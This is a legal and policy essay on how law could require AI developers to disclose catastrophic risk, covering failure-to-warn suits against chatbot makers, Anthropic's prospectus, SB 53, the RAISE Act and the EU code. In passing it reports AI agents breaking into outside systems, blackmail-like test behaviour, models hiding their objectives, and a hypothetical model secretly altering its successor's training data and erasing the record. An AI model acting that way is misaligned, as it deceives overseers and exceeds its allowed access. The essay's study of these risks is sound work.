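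A catastrophic threat rarely has a single identifiable victim, so the part of *Tarasoff* that carries over best is the option of telling the authorities. A developer that finds a user working on a nerve agent can call the police without knowing who the target is. For loss of control, *Tarasoff* is in one respect too weak a standard. The psychologist did not create Poddar and had little power over him, but a developer built its model and can usually switch it off, so it cannot easily call the model's behavior someone else's independent act.

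### The chatbot cases

Plaintiffs have begun to bring failure-to-warn claims against AI companies. Their cases concern harm to individuals, mainly suicides and killings, and the important rulings so far are preliminary.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, alleging that his conversations with a chatbot had caused it. The company argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that users had a constitutional right to receive its output as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let much of the case proceed. She treated the chatbot as a product for the design claims and declined to hold, at that stage, that its output was protected speech. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The ruling matters because product liability, including its duty to warn, might not apply to chatbots if courts treated them as services.

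The same argument is coming up in California. In February 2026 a state court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service". Coordination puts the cases under one court's management and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

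Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court and hers sued in state court, both alleging that the chatbot had fed his paranoia. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case covered the same ground. He refused on 13 April 2026, in a procedural decision that did not address whether OpenAI was liable, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

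One of Seeborg's reasons bears on catastrophic risk. He wrote that failure to warn depends on the defendant's "knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, and that the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may not be the same as the risk that he would hurt his mother. If courts separate risks that finely, the test results from June would be excellent evidence that the company knew its model could poison a water supply, while a chief executive's remark that AI could end the world would be poor evidence of it. Adams's case may show more about catastrophic risk than her son's, since she died because of someone else's conversations with the product.

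### Where the analogy fails

A warning protects people by letting them act differently. With a warning, Jenks could have sat inside the golf car. Nobody can get out of the way of a pandemic or a model that has escaped its developer's control, but a warning to a government might still lead to a rule or an order to stop.

Under the same Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must also generally do so rather than just warn about it. This rule would count against a developer that discloses a serious danger in a system card but releases the model without a reasonable safeguard that was available. Proving that such a safeguard was available may be difficult. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a model makes the choices it does.

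The most serious mismatch is timing. Liability normally comes after the harm, and human extinction would leave no plaintiffs or courts. Liability also deters companies only if they expect to be around to pay. Because a company can't lose more than it has, a disaster that kills a million people costs it no more than a smaller one that bankrupts it. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

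Courts can sometimes act earlier by ordering a company to stop. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for failing to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had since paused training its most capable models until more safeguards were in place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The judge had not yet ruled, so the request alone seems to have had some effect.

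Much of the doctrine withstands these objections. Under existing law, learning about a danger creates duties, which extend to strangers and can continue after a sale. Courts also judge a manufacturer by what an expert should have known, which discourages deliberate ignorance. None of these rules depends on how many people are in danger. But a warning about catastrophic risk would have to go mainly to those who can intervene, and come before anyone had been hurt.

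### When a warning becomes evidence

Textron's warnings helped the people suing it. The judge in the golf-car case reasoned that the dashboard decal suggested Textron assumed people did not know about the danger, which supported the claim that it should have warned them better. He drew the same inference from the warnings Textron began putting on the backs of its cars in 2008, two years after the accident. A manufacturer that had never mentioned the danger would have given him less evidence for that inference.

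On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits allege, under California's unfair competition law, that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. By mid-November no court had ruled on these claims.

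The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites the insurance warning, which Anthropic had included in a required securities filing two days earlier. The plaintiffs write that the companies have been "frank" about the danger and are right about it. They don't accuse the companies of hiding it, but treat the warnings as evidence that the companies knew what they were doing and carried on.

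Silence about catastrophic risk would not have kept a company out of the case, though a general counsel who read the complaint might well advise executives to say less. Meta is a defendant, even though the most alarming remarks the complaint's opening pages quote from Mark Zuckerberg are about "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence. The plaintiffs also rely on incidents in which AI agents hacked or tried to hack outside organizations, which they could have cited even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. The suit is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether it will make anyone less candid.

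One possible remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. US federal courts already have a limited one in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars plaintiffs from using repairs or warnings made after an injury to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning. Without such a rule, a landlord might hesitate to mend a broken step for fear that the repair would be used as evidence against him. The New Hampshire judge did not discuss the rule when he cited Textron's later warnings. In any case, the rule does not cover warnings given before anyone is hurt, which are the ones that could prevent a catastrophe.

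A safe harbor for AI could keep a developer's prompt report of a danger out of evidence while still letting plaintiffs prove the same facts from test logs, emails and testimony. Developers would have less reason to keep quiet, and victims would lose little. Immunity for any harm the company disclosed in advance would be far worse, because a developer could announce a danger, do nothing about it and owe nothing to the people it hurt.

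Even a well-drafted safe harbor would not solve Lior's problem of companies that avoid looking for risks, since they would have nothing to report. It also would not have made much difference to the November lawsuit, whose most damaging quotations come from interviews, blog posts and a securities filing. Future plaintiffs could still use all of these under a rule that protected safety reports.

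## What can securities law teach about candor to the public?

American companies have a strong legal duty to volunteer bad news about themselves, but they owe it to investors. Congress created the duty in the Securities Act of 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business to buyers and lists the risk factors that could cost them their money.

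The SEC does not judge whether a company's shares are a good investment. A company may sell shares in a hopeless business if it describes the prospects accurately, because buyers who know the facts can decline to buy. People exposed to a global catastrophe can't opt out of the risk in this way. Still, courts have spent decades deciding which risks a company must mention and how plainly, and a duty of candor to the public would raise the same questions.

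### What a company must tell investors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rulebook on disclosure, covers risk factors. A company must discuss in plain English the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, and explain how each one affects the company. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A discussion longer than 15 pages must include a summary of no more than two pages.

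Section 11 of the 1933 act enforces these rules by letting buyers sue if the registration document contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and they usually needn't have read the document. Directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. But damages cannot exceed the offering price, and buyers cannot sue more than three years after the offering.

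Securities law allows companies more silence outside registration statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's general rule against misleading statements, Rule 10b-5(b), covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and commits a pure omission if he says nothing. Section 11, which governs registration statements, covers omissions as well, so a company's legal duty of candor is strongest when it registers shares for sale.

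### Materiality

Even then, a company has to disclose only what is material, a term the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put its own nominees on the board. TSC then asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National, and a shareholder complained that nobody had properly explained how much control National already had. A lower court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, and worried that nervous companies would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important or, put another way, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

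That works for events that have already happened, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that was still uncertain. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials, was negotiating the merger but publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that the buyer eventually paid. Basic argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The Court disagreed, holding that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". An unlikely event can therefore be material if its expected magnitude is large enough.

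This rule seems well suited to catastrophic risk, which is a small or disputed chance of something enormous. The problem is that its last few words define the event's size by its effect on the company.

### Risks that have already happened

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it, after an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Its parent company, Alphabet, had told investors in its last annual report that privacy failures could harm the business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said that its risk factors had not materially changed.

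Investors sued after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let central parts of the case proceed. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Fixing the bug did not help Alphabet, because investors would still have wanted to know about it. The company later settled for $350 million.

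The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the risk to investors was still hypothetical because the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but two of the three judges rejected that argument. The Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling. Other courts are more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors can't infer anything about the present from risk factors, because risk factors are about the future. But the companies most likely to write risk factors about AI are in California, where federal courts follow the stricter rule.

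Securities law treats companies' predictions more leniently than their statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. This safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a company going public cannot rely on it until its later reports. Even without the safe harbor, courts sometimes protect well-hedged predictions under an older doctrine of their own.

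### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 in October without that protection. The risk factors would take nearly five hours to read. Mills found that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public and 50,400 in the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company.

The most famous passage in Anthropic's SEC filing is about extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also lists regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. They worry that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if companies do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gave no probability in that passage and did not say whether it shared the concern.

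Anthropic was more direct about its own systems. It wrote that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", the wording one would expect from lawyers who had read the *Alphabet* decision. It also wrote that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Elsewhere, as Mills noted, it disclosed the break-ins during tests and behavior resembling blackmail by AI models, including its own.

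Anthropic told investors that its safety work may fall behind. It said that its success depends largely on building the best models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that misaligned models could undermine its safety research. Nolan also quoted an admission that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. That admission matters to investors because the company's other assurances may depend on those measurements.

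The prospectus also contains the insurance warning that the nonprofits later quoted in their lawsuit, and concedes that Anthropic's existing policies may not provide "sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

Anthropic even listed its own candor as a risk, telling investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". The nonprofits sued 17 days later and used those statements against it. Anthropic priced its shares the following week. By then, under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a prospectus that still said only "may" would have been out of date.

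The warnings do not seem to have deterred investors. The shares sold for $83 each, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, and that the shares opened 34% higher on 19 November before giving up some of the gain. Buyers may have thought the warnings exaggerated, already known what they said, or believed them and still had some reason to buy.

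### What extinction costs a shareholder

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and its engineers think its next model has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Shareholders cannot lose more than the $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $100 billion. A 10% chance that a patent ruling bankrupts the company would give them the same expected loss. A 50% chance of a $300 billion fine would give them a larger one, $150 billion.

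With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction also means 800 million expected deaths. The shareholders' expected loss of $100 billion comes to $125 per expected death. The test for materiality does not include the harm to anyone else.

The shareholders' figure is "at most" $100 billion because the risk of extinction barely affects which investment to choose. An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by selling the shares to buy government bonds, because extinction would make the bonds worthless too. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), a mention of extinction in a prospectus could be the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error, and good lawyers could argue either.

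At 10%, the company would almost certainly disclose the risk anyway, because an expected loss of $100 billion is large even for a trillion-dollar company. At 0.01%, the expected number of deaths is still 800,000, but the shareholders' expected loss falls to $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the company's value, and a sensible lawyer might leave the risk out.

Informing shareholders also gives them little reason to object. Suppose the company could remove the 10% risk by spending a year on safety work and would then be worth $1 trillion. If it skips the work and nothing goes wrong, it will be worth $1.3 trillion. Skipping the work has an expected value of $1.17 trillion, so an investor who cared only about money would prefer the gamble even with full information. Real investors also care about staying alive, but securities law does not address that interest.

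Shareholders have the best legal claim to the truth about Anthropic's risks, but those who objected to the risks could do little except sell. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses the majority of the board. These arrangements may make the company safer by protecting it from impatient investors.

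### Candor or boilerplate?

Mills called the filing "unusually candid". The best evidence for this is what Anthropic wrote about the present. Just before asking investors for $81 billion, it disclosed that people had got around its safeguards and that its product could help a poisoner, which no company likes to tell its customers. If it had described its safeguards as complete, buyers could have sued over the false statement without proving that anyone intended to mislead them. Executives risk much less when they discuss possible catastrophes on a podcast.

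Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, downplayed the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. His criticism of the passive voice is fair. It would be hard for a court to find "Concerns have been raised" false, because the clause would be true even if everyone who ran Anthropic thought the concerns were silly.

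Some of Anthropic's staff are much blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. State of AI predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would recast such statements as regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the business. This was partly right. Anthropic told investors that a failure of safety measures to keep up "could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay reported, which is true but a severe understatement. But the prediction was wrong about the most important wording, because the prospectus did include the word "existential".

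Leaving out Hubinger's estimate would probably not make the filing legally misleading. He had already published it, so a court could treat it as part of the "total mix" of information available to investors. A court might decide differently about an equally alarming estimate that circulated only inside the company.

The length of the filing is poor evidence of candor. Companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Each warning also protects the company, because investors who lose money on a disclosed risk will struggle to argue that the company hid it. Lawyers therefore have more reason to add warnings than to remove them. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and one of its directors complained that risk factors have become excessively long and defensive, according to JD Supra's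 *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. They suggested standard baseline risks or a safe harbor from liability. A standard baseline would be shorter, but if every AI company could copy the same approved paragraph about extinction, readers would learn nothing from it about any particular company.

Disclosing a risk factor also doesn't commit a company to do anything about it. After warning that its models' abilities may outpace its safety measures, Anthropic could let that happen, and its investors could hardly complain that they weren't warned.

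On balance, the filing is candid about what Anthropic's models have already done and close to boilerplate about extinction. The law more or less encourages this, because a company may be liable if it carelessly makes a false statement about the past, but nobody can show that a sentence beginning "concerns have been raised" was false, even if the concerns turn out to be correct.

### A prospectus for everyone else

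In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, observed that the prospectus covers rogue agents, lost jobs and catastrophe as possible costs to Anthropic, but does not count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He proposed that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement".

He would find what the prospectus omits by comparing it with a register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Each of the register's 103 entries records how severe the harm was, who suffered it and whether a remedy is available. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and Polish doctors whose skills declined as they relied on AI. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. A Public Risk Statement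 would explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

That last requirement is a good one, and it applies equally to models that write safety research and models that read X-rays. The register is a weaker basis for catastrophic risk. It records only harms that have already occurred, so it could never include human extinction, and some of its entries concern systems Anthropic had no part in, such as the Dutch algorithm. A version for catastrophic risk would have to rely on near misses, test results and failed safeguards. Chakravorti also argues that these costs will eventually matter to shareholders. That may persuade a board, but the statement would be most useful for costs that never affect shareholders.

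Chakravorti bases the idea on Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware, where it is incorporated, also requires such companies to report on how they have served that purpose and those people. In his view, Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

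Delaware's statute is weaker than it sounds. The company owes the report only to its stockholders, needs to produce it only every two years and does not have to publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it. The directors set the standards for measuring success. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing duty. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's conduct materially affects a villager in Bangladesh whose life depends on its safeguards, but she has no right to the report and cannot sue.

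Companies that aren't public benefit corporations could also file a Public Risk Statement. But if filing stayed voluntary, the most careful companies would probably write the longest statements and the others would write nothing.

### Materiality for the public

A compulsory statement would need its own test of what to include. The simplest approach is to replace the investor in the Supreme Court's definition with a person exposed to the risk. A fact would then be material if there were a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in that position would consider it important in deciding how to vote, what rules to support or what precautions to take. Magnitude would mean the harm to everyone, so the 0.01% chance of extinction would easily qualify.

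If companies judged materiality by multiplying the probability of extinction by eight billion lives, almost any fact would count as material. A test result that raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion would add eight expected deaths, more than the number behind many product recalls. Developers would have to publish every odd result, producing the avalanche of trivial information that the Court was trying to avoid in *TSC*. Under the "total mix" standard, a company would instead ask whether a fact would significantly change an informed outsider's view of the danger, or of the company's ability to measure it. That standard would cover Anthropic's admission in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, but not one strange answer from a chatbot.

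Judges would still find the public's test harder to apply. Investors mostly want the same thing, and when bad news comes out, the fall in the share price shows roughly how much it mattered to them. There is no such measure for the public, which includes both people who regard extinction as science fiction and people who would shut down the industry immediately. A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by listing facts that companies must report in every case, such as the failure of a major safeguard. Securities law also does this, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out, because some items in Regulation S-K have no materiality qualifier.

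A regulator would also have to enforce the duty, because investors sue to recover money they have lost, while a public misled about catastrophic risk may have suffered no loss yet. Copying investor liability in full would be a mistake, because companies would respond with long, defensive disclosures. It would be better to be strict about what a company reports as having happened and lenient about forecasts made in good faith, roughly as securities law is after an IPO.

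The trigger for disclosure would also have to change. Companies publish a prospectus when they want to raise money from the public, so a developer that never sells shares to the public never has to publish one. Anthropic didn't have to in its first five years, even as its models became far more dangerous. A duty of candor to the public should begin when the danger arises, for example when a company starts using a model that its own tests flag as dangerous.

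AI companies could adopt the Ninth Circuit's rule about hypothetical risks in their system cards and risk reports now, without any new test of materiality. In the earlier example, a developer's model secretly altered its successor's training data in 6 of 200 trials. If the company writes that future models "could" interfere with their own training, it misleads its readers, even if its engineers have retrained the model and believe the problem is gone, just as Google had already fixed its bug.

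## What should be reported to the public, and what to regulators?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that now requires AI companies to disclose some information about catastrophic risk. All three laws use tiered disclosure, in which the public gets summaries and a government office gets more sensitive reports that it keeps confidential.

### California and New York

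California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

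Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. The law allows some redactions and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

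Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months or so, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report on the incidents, containing only anonymized, aggregated information.

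Large developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller developers, so a start-up with a very large model and little revenue must report incidents but would pay nothing under this law if it didn't.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's SB 53 because legislators rewrote it to follow that law after the governor first signed it. She signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions and public documents in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely match SB 53's. Confidential reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

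New York is stricter about time, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The 72 hours start when developers determine that an incident has occurred, or when they learn enough to reasonably believe it, so they can't gain time by putting off the decision. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file, renewed every two years, before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the new office add reporting or publication requirements later.

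The two states share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Most of it covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Under SB 53's reporting rules, a developer could learn that its model can sabotage waterworks and tell nobody, unless it had promised otherwise in its own framework. Suppose its testers discovered this in June. The test hurt nobody and the model didn't deceive anyone, so there was no critical safety incident. The developer published its transparency report in January and doesn't have to publish another until it releases another model or substantially modifies this one. The quarterly summaries cover only internal use.

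The case of the model that tampered with its successor's training data is less clear-cut. If the model did so during ordinary work, the developer would probably have to report it. If the 200 trials were a test designed to provoke sabotage, the episode might appear only in a quarterly summary. The developer would be the first to decide which description was right.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "systemic risk", which makes it subject to the Act's strictest duties for such models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

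The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up. Companies don't have to sign the code, but regulators presume that those who follow it are complying with the Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public is entitled only to summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

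Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days to report less severe incidents. The code also requires signatories to track relevant information throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's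 size.

### Washington's accord and three bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. Reuters named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but the public would learn something from an audit only if somebody published the findings.

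Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. The FRONTIER Act's original version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Its revised version and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both have independent organizations verify what companies report. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

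The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external, so officials could see the results for themselves. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the companies would probably release several more generations of models in that time.

All three proposals would fill a serious gap in SB 53, which has no systematic way to check that companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

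### What a good risk report contains

A company asked for a summary can provide one that tells readers little. If the developer whose model tampered with its successor wrote that it had "identified and addressed an alignment issue during internal testing" and considered the remaining risk low, readers could not check any of it.

A good risk report makes an argument that an expert could challenge. It describes a way the company's models could cause a catastrophe, then gives evidence that they are incapable of it or that the safeguards would stop them. This kind of argument is called a safety case. In the example, the report would disclose how often the model altered the data, that it erased the record, and that two engineers doubt the fix.

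The report would also need to describe what the model can still access. A model that might be hiding its intentions is much more dangerous if it can change training data without a person's approval. Readers would want to know how hard the company tried to defeat its own safeguards, and what result would make it take the model off this work.

A conclusion is easier to trust if someone outside the company has seen the evidence. If that person disagrees, as METR did with Anthropic, a good report would include both the disagreement and the company's response.

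Risk reports also go out of date. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues proposed a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They endorsed a suggestion that a report's length should depend on how much has changed, so a company with nothing new could mostly reaffirm its last one. They would still want the company to report new uses of a model that was no more capable than before, for example if it had been fixing bugs on a website and began writing training data.

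### Models inside the company

Outsiders know least about internal deployment, so Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for companies to answer about it, grouped into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list covers models that do privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. It includes models that are also sold to customers, because a model with access to a training pipeline can be much more dangerous than the same model in a customer's browser.

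On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where their abilities differ most. It would report the internal models' scores on a few public tests and the share of its internal computing they use. Public tests would let outsiders compare companies, which they can't do with a company's in-house problems. But the best models may soon score too high on some public tests for the results to mean much. News of a sudden rise in computing for internal models might push rivals to speed up, so Charnock and colleagues would have companies give regulators the sensitive figures and either publish rounded ones or delay publication.

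Usage covers the tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. That proportion may be the most informative number on the list. If models make 200 changes a day and experts review 5% of them, no expert has reviewed the other 190. The scrutiny such a figure would attract is a good reason to ask for it, though it may also make companies reluctant to publish it.

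Safety mitigations are harder to publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behavior and safeguards that catch it misbehaving. Companies can usually describe their training methods without revealing a weakness, but an exact description of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misaligned model get around it. In 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. A company should tell the public about an exercise like that and whether it fixed the vulnerabilities, but describe the methods only in a confidential report.

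Governance covers who can use the models, what uses the company forbids, which behavior it watches for and how it would respond. For example, Anthropic reported that it set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, so readers can judge whether that was long enough. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could make companies examine themselves less closely, and that a company might use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

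If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

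These are good choices because a company could answer them all without explaining how to defeat a safeguard. But Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let companies decide which answers to publish. They count damage to a company's reputation among the risks of disclosure and suggest confidential reviews as one way to reduce that risk. Confidentiality may well make companies more candid with reviewers. Still, avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting security, and a company that decides alone will be tempted to confuse the two.

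### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' break-in on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own. By then there was also a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also introduced it on 23 July, though they must have started work on it earlier.

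If OpenAI had told only California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic would probably not have known to look. The office's first annual report was not due until 2027 and would not have named OpenAI. SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to tell the office. Unless the break-in hurt someone or did catastrophic damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

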